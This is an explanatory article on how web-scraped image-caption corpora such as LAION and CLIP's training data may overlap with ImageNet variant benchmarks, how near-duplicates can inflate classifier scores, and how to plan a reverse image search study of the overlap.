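# Overlap between web-scraped training data and image benchmarks, and how to check it with reverse image search

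## Web-scraped training data, ImageNet and its variants

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a list of classes, such as "goldfish" or "acoustic guitar". Researchers compare classifiers on a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled test images, and the score measures generalisation only if the model was not trained on those images. For about a decade this was fairly easy to ensure, because most researchers trained on ImageNet, a curated collection with its own separate test images. Many image models are now first trained on a corpus of hundreds of millions of images scraped from the web, usually with captions. Most of the test images are on the web too, so the corpus may contain some of them, or near copies of them. This is called overlap, and the overlap rate is the share of test images affected.

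Overlap matters most for claims about robustness, meaning how well a model's accuracy holds up on pictures unlike those it trained on. If the training data already includes the unusual test pictures, accuracy on them no longer measures robustness.

### How a web-scraped corpus comes about

LAION-400M, which the open-data group LAION released in 2021, is a good example because LAION published both the dataset and the method used to build it. The data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *LAION-5B* (2022), which describes a larger successor to LAION-400M, the organisation behind Common Crawl has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month.

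In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) describe how they collected pairs of pictures and captions from the archive. Their programs searched its metadata for image tags with alt-text, the short description a web page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture, and used that text as the caption. The programs downloaded each picture and dropped the pair if the alt-text had fewer than 5 characters or the file was smaller than 5 kilobytes. They also dropped repeats, identified by web address and alt-text. An existing model, CLIP, then computed an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each picture and each caption. The embeddings of a well-matched picture and caption point in nearly the same direction. Cosine similarity measures this on a scale from -1 to 1, and Schuhmann and colleagues dropped pairs below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They also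 used the embeddings to screen out illegal content, and 413 million pairs remained.

Nobody reviews the pictures individually, and none of these filters compares them with any benchmark. Deduplication compares URLs and captions rather than pixels, so a photograph copied by ten websites can enter the corpus ten times. If anything, the final filter favours the kind of picture that benchmarks contain, since a clear photograph of a goldfish captioned "goldfish" passes easily.

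LAION published the image URLs, captions and embeddings, but users must download the images themselves. It also published an index for searching the embeddings quickly, which makes the dataset unusually easy to inspect. The successor, LAION-5B, was built the same way with slightly looser thresholds (0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others) and contains 5.85 billion image-caption pairs.

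### CLIP and zero-shot classification

LAION's filter uses CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), the model whose robustness started much of the argument about overlap. OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, by Radford, Kim and colleagues, who trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs they had collected themselves. They searched public web sources for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, a dictionary that groups English words by concept. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, so the search covered the names of all the ImageNet classes. CLIP's corpus therefore probably contains pictures of the same things as ImageNet, though not necessarily ImageNet's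 own pictures.

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications of CLIP use open datasets instead, especially LAION's. Outsiders can search the training data of a LAION-trained replication, but can only guess what was in the original's.

CLIP consists of two neural networks, one that turns a picture into an embedding and one that does the same for a text. They are trained on batches of 32,768 picture-caption pairs. For each batch, the program computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Of these similarities, 32,768 belong to true pairs and the rest, a little over a billion, to wrong ones. For each picture, the program converts its similarities to all the captions into probabilities, and the training penalty is high when the true caption gets a low probability. It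 applies the same penalty in the other direction, from each caption to all the pictures. Adjusting the networks to lower the penalty moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of wrong pairs further apart. Radford and colleagues ran through the corpus 32 times and altered the pictures only by cropping each one to a random square.

To classify a picture, the user writes the name or a short description of every class, and the text network embeds each one. The image network embeds the picture, and the class text with the highest cosine similarity to it is the answer. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the benchmark's labelled examples. CLIP used it to match the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. A test picture may still have been among the 400 million that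 CLIP trained on, with whatever caption some website gave it.

### ImageNet and where its pictures came from

The version of ImageNet that most papers use has 1,000 classes, and ImageNet's download page lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for it. The organisers never published the test labels, so researchers nearly always report accuracy on the validation images, and "the ImageNet benchmark" in practice means this validation set.

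According to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while its validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-hosting site. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then selected the pictures that showed the right object, following instructions to exclude paintings and drawings. Both sets therefore consist of pictures that were online by 2012, and anyone may have reposted them since.

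### The variants

Several groups have built further test sets for the ImageNet classes, each with a deliberate distribution shift, meaning a systematic difference between a model's training images and its test images. The variants take their images from different sources, and the source determines whether a web crawl can contain copies of them.

ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift. Recht and colleagues built a fresh test set by the original procedure to see whether classifiers would do as well on it, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. They searched Flickr for photographs from the year after ImageNet's final release in July 2012, extended the period to two years for classes that ran short, and chose 10,000 pictures from 208,145 candidates. They used later dates partly to avoid near-duplicates of ImageNet's own pictures. They also looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of every candidate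 by three measures: raw pixel differences, the internal features of a neural network, and a standard index of structural similarity. They reviewed the closest pairs by eye and removed the duplicates, because a model usually gets its training pictures right, so a close copy of one mostly shows what the model has memorised.

These precautions all concerned ImageNet. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2024) reports that LAION-400M draws on web pages from 2014 to 2021. The ImageNetV2 photographs were on Flickr for nearly all of that period.

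In *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-Sketch from Google Images results. They searched for "sketch of" followed by each class name, restricted the results to black and white, took 100 pictures per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. The finished set has 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated versions, so some of the test images are altered copies of others. Google Images only returns pictures it has found on public pages, so ImageNet-Sketch is highly exposed to web crawls.

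ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) has 30,000 pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, shown as cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and other renditions. For *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues gathered them mainly from Flickr, with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon". They deliberately collected the kinds of images that ImageNet's annotators had to leave out. They also included line drawings from an earlier collection, apparently ImageNet-Sketch, after removing mirrored duplicates. A training corpus that contains a copy of one of these drawings may therefore overlap with both benchmarks.

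In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that existing classifiers got wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 classes from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, the nature-observation site iNaturalist and other sites, and discarded every picture that either of two ResNet-50 classifiers could recognise. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. A second filter, meant to stop a few common misclassifications from dominating, left 1,452, from which they selected 80 by hand. The first filter probably also removed photographs with a near-duplicate among ImageNet's training images, since a classifier usually gets its own training images right. It did not protect against duplicates in a web crawl, because the ResNet-50s had not been trained on those images.

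ObjectNet is the exception because its pictures did not come from the web, so no copy could have been online before the dataset was released. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers photograph objects in their own homes, with the rotation, background and camera angle assigned at random. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

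To keep track of copies, Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every image in their benchmark, which users must remove before testing. They had in mind an earlier finding that ImageNet overlapped with a popular benchmark of bird photographs. They argued that the border would let anyone use reverse image search (a search that takes a picture as its query) to find out whether a test image had ended up in a training set, and they urged other benchmark makers to do the same. The licence terms, as Hugging Face reproduces them on its download page, forbid using the images to tune any model and allow single images on the web only with their border. These terms rely on people to follow them, since a scraper that collects image tags does not check licences.

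Stylized ImageNet needs separate treatment because its pictures are altered ImageNet pictures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) repainted every ImageNet image once with a style-transfer program, which keeps the outlines of objects but replaces the surface texture with that of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet has the right class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of ordinary test images and 16.4% of the repainted ones. The repainted images are unlikely to appear on ordinary web pages, but the original photographs may well appear there, so anyone checking for overlap has to decide which of the two to search for.

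### Three degrees of likeness

"The model has seen this picture" can mean several things, and overlap rates depend heavily on which meaning the searcher uses.

An exact duplicate is the same file, or the same picture with no visible change. For example, a pond-keeping blog copies the dragonfly photograph and posts it unchanged.

A near-duplicate is the same picture after cropping, resizing, recompression or recolouring, or another frame of the same scene. For example, a blog might crop a photograph to a square and save it at half the size, or the photographer might post another shot taken within two seconds of it, in which the subject has moved slightly.

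A similar image is a different picture that shares content and style with the test image. For example, two photographers might each take a close-up of a red dragonfly on a reed, at different ponds. Neither picture is a copy of the other, but a classifier trained on one may classify the other almost as easily.

The definitions leave some hard cases. When Recht and colleagues collected their Flickr candidates in date order, they got many pictures of the same gymnastics scenes from the 2012 Olympics and treated them as near-duplicates, but photographs of one scene taken from different seats could reasonably count as different images. A photograph and its repainted version in Stylized ImageNet share little beyond an outline, so the change is more than recolouring, although the repainted version does derive from the photograph.

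### Effective robustness

A model with a higher score on ordinary images usually has a higher score on shifted ones too, so a good result on ImageNet-Sketch may only reflect a better classifier all round. Effective robustness is an attempt to subtract this. Write acc1 for a model's accuracy on the standard test set, normally ImageNet validation, and acc2 for its accuracy on a shifted one. Then

effective robustness = acc2 − β(acc1)

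where β is the trend fitted to models that trained on ImageNet alone. It gives the shifted accuracy one would expect from a model with that standard accuracy.

Such trends can be very regular. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues fitted the line β(acc1) = 1.11 × acc1 − 20.2, in percentage points, across dozens of classifiers, and the models ranked almost the same on both test sets. A straight line fits less well when accuracies cover a wide range, so in that case they stretched both axes with a probit transformation before fitting it.

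As an example with invented numbers, suppose that ImageNet-trained models follow β(acc1) = acc1 − 30 on a set of sketches. A model trained on web data scores 70% on ImageNet and 60% on the sketches. The trend predicts 70 − 30 = 40% on the sketches, so the model's effective robustness is 60 − 40 = 20 points. A large ImageNet-trained model that scores 85% on ImageNet and 55% on the sketches has an effective robustness of zero, because the trend predicts 55%.

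The formula doesn't account for the training corpus, and overlap can change either term. If copies of the sketches in the corpus raise acc2, effective robustness goes up. If copies of the ImageNet validation images raise acc1, β(acc1) also rises and effective robustness goes down. If the corpus contains both kinds of copy, the model could appear more robust, less robust or unchanged.

### Different from ImageNet, but not from the web

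Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. One possible explanation is that learning from captions yields a more general grasp of what objects look like. Another is that CLIP's web-scraped training data may already have included pictures like those in the ImageNet variants. The variants' creators deliberately collected pictures that differ from ImageNet's training images, but nothing in their procedures makes the pictures differ from a web crawl, and most of them came from the web.

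Hendrycks and his co-authors had already found in their ImageNet-R paper that a network first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures did better on renditions. They did not attribute the gain to the extra training itself, because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them. Shirali and Hardt made a more systematic comparison by searching the captions of LAION-400M for the ImageNet classes and building a parallel collection of 822,000 pictures in 915 classes. Within a class, the LAION pictures were more varied than ImageNet's, and the accuracy of ImageNet-trained models fell by 5 to 12 points on them. They attribute this to ImageNet's human annotators, who saw the candidate pictures and tended to keep the stereotypical ones. A corpus collected without this step is more varied and may well include pictures like those in the ImageNet variants.

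Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that web-scraped data already contains the kinds of distortion found in ImageNet-C, a variant that adds blur, noise, fake weather and compression damage to ImageNet's validation images. They searched LAION for the names of these defects and easily found pictures that had them. They also calculated the Fréchet distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of embeddings, between LAION and each benchmark. It was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for a new benchmark with distortions they had invented to be rare online. This measure is crude, and it compares types of picture rather than detecting copies of particular ones. Still, the results support their suggestion that CLIP's better scores on the older tests may partly reflect a smaller gap between training and test data.

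*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) still lists ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, R and Sketch among its standard "out-of-distribution" benchmarks, meaning tests that lie outside what a model trained on. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) applies the same label to ImageNetV2, Sketch, A and R in a study of CLIP itself. The label is correct for models trained on ImageNet, but for CLIP it is an assumption, because OpenAI has not released the 400 million pictures CLIP trained on. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch could mean that the model recognises goldfish in any drawing style, that it trained on thousands of other goldfish sketches, or that it trained on the test sketches themselves.

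## Why a near-duplicate in the training data can raise a score

A copy of a test image in the training data can raise the score only if the model learns something from it that still helps when the model is tested on that image.

### From the copy to the right answer

In the dragonfly example, the original photograph is in a benchmark, and a smaller, cropped version from a pond-keeping blog ended up in the training corpus. The copy comes with text. In supervised training, where people have already sorted the pictures into classes, this text is a class label. In a web corpus, it is the blog's caption, such as "red dragonfly on a reed".

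Each time the photograph comes up in training, the program adjusts the network to make this text a slightly more probable answer for it. In CLIP, that means moving the embeddings of the photograph and its caption closer together. Much of what the network learns this way applies to dragonflies in general, but some of it applies only to this photograph, which researchers call memorisation. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measure it by training two CLIP models on the same data but withholding certain picture-caption pairs from one of them. If the model trained on a pair matches its picture and caption much better than the other model does, it has memorised the pair.

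During training, the program crops each picture at random, and in many set-ups it also mirrors or recolours it, while the text stays the same. The network therefore learns to give the same answer for all the altered versions. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, point out that near-duplicates differ in just these ways, so random alteration effectively adds a near-duplicate test image to the training set. Cropping alone, as in CLIP's training, should help less with a recoloured copy.

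At test time, the original photograph gets an embedding close to that of the blog's version, which training has already moved towards the embedding of the words "red dragonfly". The embedding of the class text for "dragonfly" is nearby, so the model answers correctly. It might have done so without the blog's copy, but if the insect is half hidden or the light is odd, the copy may be the reason the model is right. The answer is still scored like any other correct answer.

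### What the model needs in order to use the copy

A near-duplicate image can raise a score only if the text paired with it bears on the test question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, tested this on Pearl, a program trained on human ratings to grade image captions. Each sample is a picture with a caption and a person's rating of that caption. Pearl's usual training set contains 68% of the samples in one of the test sets, so they trained Pearl with and without these samples. Including them raised Pearl's agreement with the human raters only on those samples. Agreement barely improved on test samples whose picture appeared in training with a different caption.

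A classifier gains little from a copy captioned "our holiday in Crete", because the caption doesn't say what object the image shows. LAION's filter drops many such pairs, so the copies that remain in its corpus probably tend to have useful text. Even a useful caption can be too general, though. "My dog" doesn't identify which of ImageNet's more than one hundred dog breeds is in the image.

The network also needs enough capacity to remember which label goes with the image, and it usually needs to see the pair enough times. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) reports experiments on thumbnail photographs with random labels, which a network can only get right by memorising them. Larger training sets required wider networks. The study also measured how many times a network had to see each picture before it got 95% of the training set right. As the training set grew, the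 fitted number of times levelled off at about 35 for random labels and about 10 for true ones.

CLIP's training made 32 passes through its corpus, so a photograph copied by ten websites may have been used 320 times. The thresholds won't carry over directly, because CLIP's network and corpus are far larger and an accurate caption is easier to learn than a random label. Repetition may not be necessary, since Wang and colleagues found the same kinds of pairs among the most memorised when they trained a CLIP model on data it saw only once. Their larger CLIP model memorised slightly more than the smaller one, with average memorisation scores of 0.457 and 0.438.

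A model can retain a pair from its training data without scoring much higher because of it. In the captioning study, Pearl's gain grew with every pass through the training data, while the gain for DENEB, a similar grader, stayed below one point. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain depends on the model and on how often the training set repeats a sample. Pearl's training set lists a caption once for every rating it received, sometimes eight times, and DENEB's lists each caption once. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports similar results for language models. When researchers deliberately put test questions into the training text, the benefit grew with both model size and repetition.

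### The duplicates in CIFAR

The best-known measurement of this effect in image classification predates CLIP and concerns CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Both come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million pictures gathered through image search engines. With so many pictures from the same searches, some test images were bound to resemble training images closely.

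To find duplicates, Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training images and used it to compute an embedding for every picture. For each test image, they looked up the nearest training image. One person then went through the pairs, closest first, and labelled each as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate, very similar or different, stopping after 20 pairs in a row were labelled different. "Very similar" meant that the difference showed only at second glance. The published totals count the first three categories as duplicates, so they include some pairs of images that are only similar.

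In CIFAR-10, 286 test images had such a match in the training set and 39 more had one within the test set, together 3.3% of the test images. The figures for CIFAR-100 were 891 and 104, or 10%. These rates depend on how similar two images must be to count as a match. Barz and Denzler note that Recht and his co-authors had given a rate of 8% for CIFAR-10.

ResNet-110, a standard network, made no errors on the CIFAR-10 test images that had a match in the training set, while its error rate on the full test set was 5.3%. On CIFAR-100, its error rate was 2.9% on the matched images and 26.1% overall. Barz and Denzler replaced every duplicate in the test sets with a new picture from Tiny Images, after checking each replacement against its three nearest neighbours, and left the training sets unchanged. Across six network designs, the average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and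 2.73 points on CIFAR-100.

Memorisation accounts for only part of that rise. The published figures imply that removing the 891 matched pictures from CIFAR-100 would raise ResNet-110's error rate from 26.1% to about 28.3%. Replacing them raised it to 29.2%, so the new pictures were probably somewhat harder than the ones that stayed.

The ranking of the six designs did not change on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 two of them swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 points apart, or one picture in 10,000. All six benefited from the copies because they had trained on the same ones and had enough capacity to memorise them. Barz and Denzler worried more about unpublished designs. A smaller network might generalise just as well and still look worse because it could not memorise the duplicates. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives some support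 to this. A training penalty that discourages memorisation lowered accuracy less on the duplicate-free version of CIFAR-100 than on the original.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, ran a more tightly controlled test on images of malware. Security researchers make these images by turning the bytes of a malicious program into grey pixels, then train classifiers to recognise which family the program belongs to. On all seven benchmarks where Larson and Leach retrained classifiers, the classifiers correctly labelled at least 94% of the test images that had a near-duplicate in the training data. When they removed the duplicates, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven.

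Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set, which alone could lower accuracy. The researchers therefore trained more networks on sets that included the extra copies of training images but no copy of any test image. The extra copies did not improve accuracy, so the drop came from the test images that no longer had a copy in the training set.

The other two benchmarks showed no significant drop. A near-duplicate cannot raise a score much when the model would have classified the image correctly anyway. In Malimg, one of the two, about a third of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data, but the classifier still got 99.1% right without the duplicates, compared with 99.6% with them.

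The effect of near-duplicates varies just as much with medical images. In *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media*, a study of ear photographs, 84 of the 160 test images from one source had a near-duplicate in the training data, and every type of model scored significantly higher on those images. In *From benchmark to user*, an audit of an oral health detector, 17% of the test images had one, but leaving them out only changed the main accuracy measure from 0.771 to 0.772. The detector did worse on the duplicated images, which each contained more objects to find. An overlap rate is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect unless someone also measures accuracy on the affected images.

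### Copies with the wrong label

ImageNet's training and validation images overlap, and most of the overlap lowers scores. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used CLIP embeddings to search the training images for copies of validation images. They counted a pair as identical at a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more and as near-identical between 0.95 and 0.98. Of the 789 validation images with an identical match, 778 had a different label from their training copy. They then tested two networks trained on ImageNet's labelled training images.

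| Validation images | Number | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| Identical match, same label | 11 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical match, different label | 778 | 29.2% | 30.7% |
| Near-identical match, same label | 812 | 96.1% | 95.4% |
| Near-identical match, different label | 868 | 31.0% | 32.3% |

A copy can lower a score because the benchmark accepts only one label per picture. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture labelled "computer mouse" in the validation set and an altered version of it labelled "mousetrap" in the training set. A network that has memorised the training version will answer "mousetrap" for the validation picture and be marked wrong.

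The perfect score on the 11 images with matching labels is weak evidence. A classifier that had memorized none of them but had an 80% chance of being right on each would get all 11 right about 9% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 72% to 100%, which includes ResNet-50's ordinary score. ResNet-152's identical result adds little because it comes from the same 11 pictures. The 812 near-identical matches are better evidence, since 96% on that many pictures is far above what chance would produce. But pictures that appear twice under the same label may be easier than average, for instance because they show a famous building.

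The 11 may not be exact duplicates either. Kisel and colleagues compared pixels instead of embeddings and found 797 validation images with an exact duplicate in the training set, the same number that Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had identified in *When does dough become a bagel?* Each had a different label from its copy. This would make sense if ImageNet's makers had removed duplicates within each class but not between classes.

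The 29% on conflicting labels does not measure memorisation alone, either. A picture that ended up in two classes often shows two objects, or something that fits both descriptions, and any model will struggle with it. Kisel and colleagues recalculated accuracy without the 797 pictures. EfficientNetV2, a supervised network, rose from 85.6% to 86.5%, and OpenCLIP, a zero-shot model, from 84.6% to 85.3%. These figures imply that the supervised network got about 27% of the 797 right and the zero-shot model about 44%. The zero-shot model did badly even though it had not trained on ImageNet's conflicting labels, so the pictures are evidently hard in themselves. The memorised labels probably account for some of the gap between the two, though the models differ in other ways too.

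Captions can also conflict with a benchmark's labels. Kisel and colleagues found that every validation picture in ImageNet's "canoe" class shows a kayak. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of them when the class text was "canoe" and all of them when it was "kayak". If a web corpus contained one of these pictures with the accurate caption "kayaking on the lake", training on that pair could move the model away from the benchmark's label.

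### Unequal overlap between models

If every model has trained on the same copies, scores are too high but comparisons between models may still hold, as they did on CIFAR. But web-trained models usually have different corpora. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each get 70% of unfamiliar test pictures right. One of them has trained on copies of a tenth of the test set and gets 95% of those pictures right. Its score is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 95 = 72.5%, so it appears 2.5 points better than an equally good model. Ramos and colleagues consider this the main danger for zero-shot comparisons, because the models have trained on different data with unknown overlap.

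Such overlap has been documented for models that grade image captions. Pearl's training set contains 68% of the samples in the test set mentioned above, DENEB's contains 50%, and Polos's contains none. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the original papers avoided the problem by testing each grader on sets that its own training data did not duplicate. But comparing all three on that one test set gives Pearl and DENEB an advantage.

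Unequal overlap doesn't necessarily change a ranking. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the order of language models mostly stays the same. The robustness claims about CLIP are more vulnerable to overlap than a leaderboard is, because they depend on the size of a gap as well as on which model is ahead.

### Overlap that no picture match reveals

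Training and test data can also overlap when different photographs show the same object. In ImageNet's validation set, 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set. Kisel and colleagues classed some of these photographs as near-duplicates, but photographs taken from different sides of the building in different years are different pictures. A network can still do well on the class by learning to recognise one building.

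*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of overlap in pathology, where models answer questions about digitised microscope slides of tissue. Most public slides come from one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas. Its barcodes identify the institution that supplied the tissue, the patient and the slide, so the overlap can be counted without comparing images.

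The training set of one dataset, WSI-Bench, included 92% of the patients in one benchmark, all the patients in another, and 83% of the patients in WSI-Bench's own test set. In another dataset, WSI-VQA, no patient appeared in both the training and test sets, but every hospital that supplied slides to the test set also supplied slides to the training set.

Sharing a hospital matters because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Zhang and colleagues computed embeddings of 6,756 slides with two existing pathology models. Slides from different patients at the same hospital were more alike than slides from different hospitals, and slides from the same patient were more alike still. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from the embedding, scoring 0.96 and 0.98 for the two models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a hospital mostly supplied slides of one type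 of cancer, a model could answer a question about the diagnosis by recognising the stain.

The evidence that overlap raises scores is weaker. In the audit, a published model, WSI-LLaVA, scored 3 to 8 points higher on a benchmark's overlapping cases than on its clean ones in all four subsets examined. The largest gap, 7.5 points on questions about microscopic detail, rests on only 14 clean cases, and one more correct answer among them would have nearly closed it. In the biggest subset, the gap was 3.8 points with a standard error of roughly 7. One subset contains another, so the four results are not independent confirmations, although the audit treats them as such. The audit describes the size of the gap as imprecise and does not separate the effect of a shared patient from that of a shared hospital.

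This kind of audit is easier in pathology because the barcodes exist. A photograph in a web crawl has no reliable record of who took it or which animal, building or drawing series it shows. *From benchmark to user* had the same problem with its mouth photographs, where none of its methods could detect that two photographs showed the same lesion.

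## Running a reverse image search on a sample of test images

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so outsiders who suspect it contains copies of test images have to start by searching the public web. Running a few hundred test images through reverse image search engines gives an estimate of how many have a copy on a public page, but it doesn't show whether any of those copies entered a training corpus.

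### How the engines find a picture

TinEye, a Canadian search engine that opened in 2008, matches pictures by their fingerprints. According to TinEye, it computes a compact signature from the submitted picture and compares it with the signature of every picture in its index, ignoring file names and metadata. TinEye's description doesn't cover how it computes the signature, but a simple perceptual hash (a short code computed from a picture's coarse appearance) shows the principle. To compute this hash, a program shrinks the picture to 8 rows of 9 grey squares and records which square is lighter in each pair of neighbours in a row. The 8 comparisons in each of the 8 rows give a 64-bit code. Halving the picture's size or compressing it more heavily changes few of these bits, while two unrelated pictures agree on about half.

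If the engine accepts a match when at most 4 of the 64 bits differ, two random codes would match about 4 times in 100 trillion. Archivarix, whose Echo service links to web archives and search engines, puts TinEye's index at about 79 billion images in 2026, so one search would produce about 0.003 accidental matches. Accidental matches will be more common with real pictures, because many share patterns such as a bright sky above dark ground. Still, the low rate explains why a fingerprint search can return nothing when the index holds no copy. This simple code would miss a heavily cropped copy, because cropping shifts every square. TinEye does find cropped copies, so its fingerprints must record more, probably many small details of each picture separately.

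An engine that uses embeddings instead ranks the pictures in its index by how close their embeddings are to the query's. Some picture is always the nearest, so a photograph of a red dragonfly taken this morning will bring back pages of other red dragonflies even though the index can't contain a copy of it. Google and Microsoft don't describe their methods on their help pages, but both engines return pictures that only resemble the query, as an embedding search would.

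An empty results page from TinEye means that the program recognised no copy of the image in its index. With Google or Bing, a person has to look through the results and decide that none of them is a copy, which takes longer and leaves more room for error.

Fingerprint searches may miss some copies and return false matches. TinEye lists cropped, colour-adjusted, resized, heavily edited and slightly rotated copies among those it finds, but not mirrored ones. It does not usually match different pictures of the same thing, but it has done so for famous landmarks, which many people photograph from the same spot. The Buenos Aires planetarium, which appears in most of the images in ImageNet's "planetarium" class, could easily cause such false matches.

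### What the engines offer in 2026

| Engine | What it returns | Index size | Dates | Automated searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | Copies, including altered ones | About 79 billion images | Date its crawler first found each copy, with sorting by date | Paid |
| Google Lens | Pages with the picture or similar ones | Larger than TinEye's, according to TinEye | Approximate first-seen date, in some regions | Help page covers manual searches only |
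| Bing Visual Search | Pages with the picture, and related pictures | Not published | None described on the help page | Ended in August 2025 |

TinEye is the best fit for an overlap search, partly because of what it indexes. It crawls stock-photo sites and collections such as Wikipedia and Flickr more often than other sites, and the pictures in most of the ImageNet variants came from Flickr. It mostly leaves out social media, because most of those sites forbid indexing. In a comparison with Google, TinEye says that it also keeps results whose pages have since disappeared. That helps with older models, since a page that was online when a company collected its training data may now be gone. TinEye concedes in the same comparison that Google has the larger index but claims to return fewer false positives, though a company's judgement of its own product is weak evidence.

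TinEye allows 100 free searches a day and 300 a week, according to its page *Is there a limit to how many searches I can do?* The free searches are for non-commercial use, and a captcha on shared connections screens out automated searches. Running searches from a program requires paid access to TinEye's API. TinEye's *Signing up and purchasing searches* lists a price of $200 for 5,000 searches, and an undated TinEye price list offers 10,000 for $300 and 50,000 for $1,000.

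At those prices, sampling is hardly necessary on TinEye. Submitting all 10,000 images of ImageNetV2 twice, once whole and once cropped, would take 20,000 searches and cost $600. According to the documentation for TinEye's programming library, the API also reports the current number of images in the index. That number is worth recording on the day of the search. The free test version of the API is unsuitable for a trial run of the study because it returns the same picture of a cat for every query.

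Google offers less control. Lens, its tool for searching with a picture, has a panel called "About this image". According to Google's *Learn more about an image*, the panel may show when Google first saw the picture, other pages that use it, and pages where it appeared much earlier. Each of these can also refer to "visually similar images", so the date may belong to a different photograph. Google also ranks the pages partly by how helpful they are, so a copy on an unhelpful page, such as a spam site, could appear far down the list even though a web crawler would collect it as readily as any other.

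Bing still supports manual reverse image searches, but it is no longer an option for large automated studies. The results of a manual search include pages that use the picture as well as related pictures, according to Microsoft's *Using Bing Visual Search*. Microsoft scheduled all its Bing search APIs to shut down on August 11, 2025, and Archivarix confirms that the Visual Search API is gone. As a replacement, Microsoft recommended a service that feeds search results to a language model, but Neowin (2025) quotes a developer's objection that this service does not give users the raw results, which an overlap check needs.

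Yandex, the Russian search engine, also supports searching by image. One estimate of its index size is 10 billion images, but the estimate is undated and therefore of little use. Yandex makes sense as an extra engine for manual searches, but anyone planning to automate them should read its current terms first.

### Fixing the question and drawing the sample

The searcher should write down the question before running any search, because it is tempting to change it after seeing the results. A workable version is "What share of ImageNetV2's images have an exact duplicate or near-duplicate on a public web page?", which specifies the benchmark and how similar a match must be. A question about a particular model also needs a date, since a copy posted in 2024 cannot have influenced a model trained in 2020.

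For Stylized ImageNet, the searcher must also specify whether the search is for the repainted pictures or the original photographs. For ImageNet-Sketch, the searcher must decide whether to count a drawing and its flipped version as one test image or two.

The sample has to be random, because people who pick test images by eye tend to pick striking ones, which are also the ones that other websites copy. Stratifying the sample, or drawing a set number of images from each class, prevents one heavily copied class from dominating by chance. ImageNetV2 has 1,000 classes of 10 images, so a sample of 300 can't cover them all. The searcher can instead draw 300 classes at random and then one image from each, which still gives every image in the benchmark the same 3 in 100 chance of selection. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, of unequal size, so the searcher can draw from every class in proportion to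 its size, which comes to one or two images for most classes.

The sample should be final before the first search. Images that turn out to be awkward to search, such as nearly blank ones, should stay in it.

### Submitting the pictures

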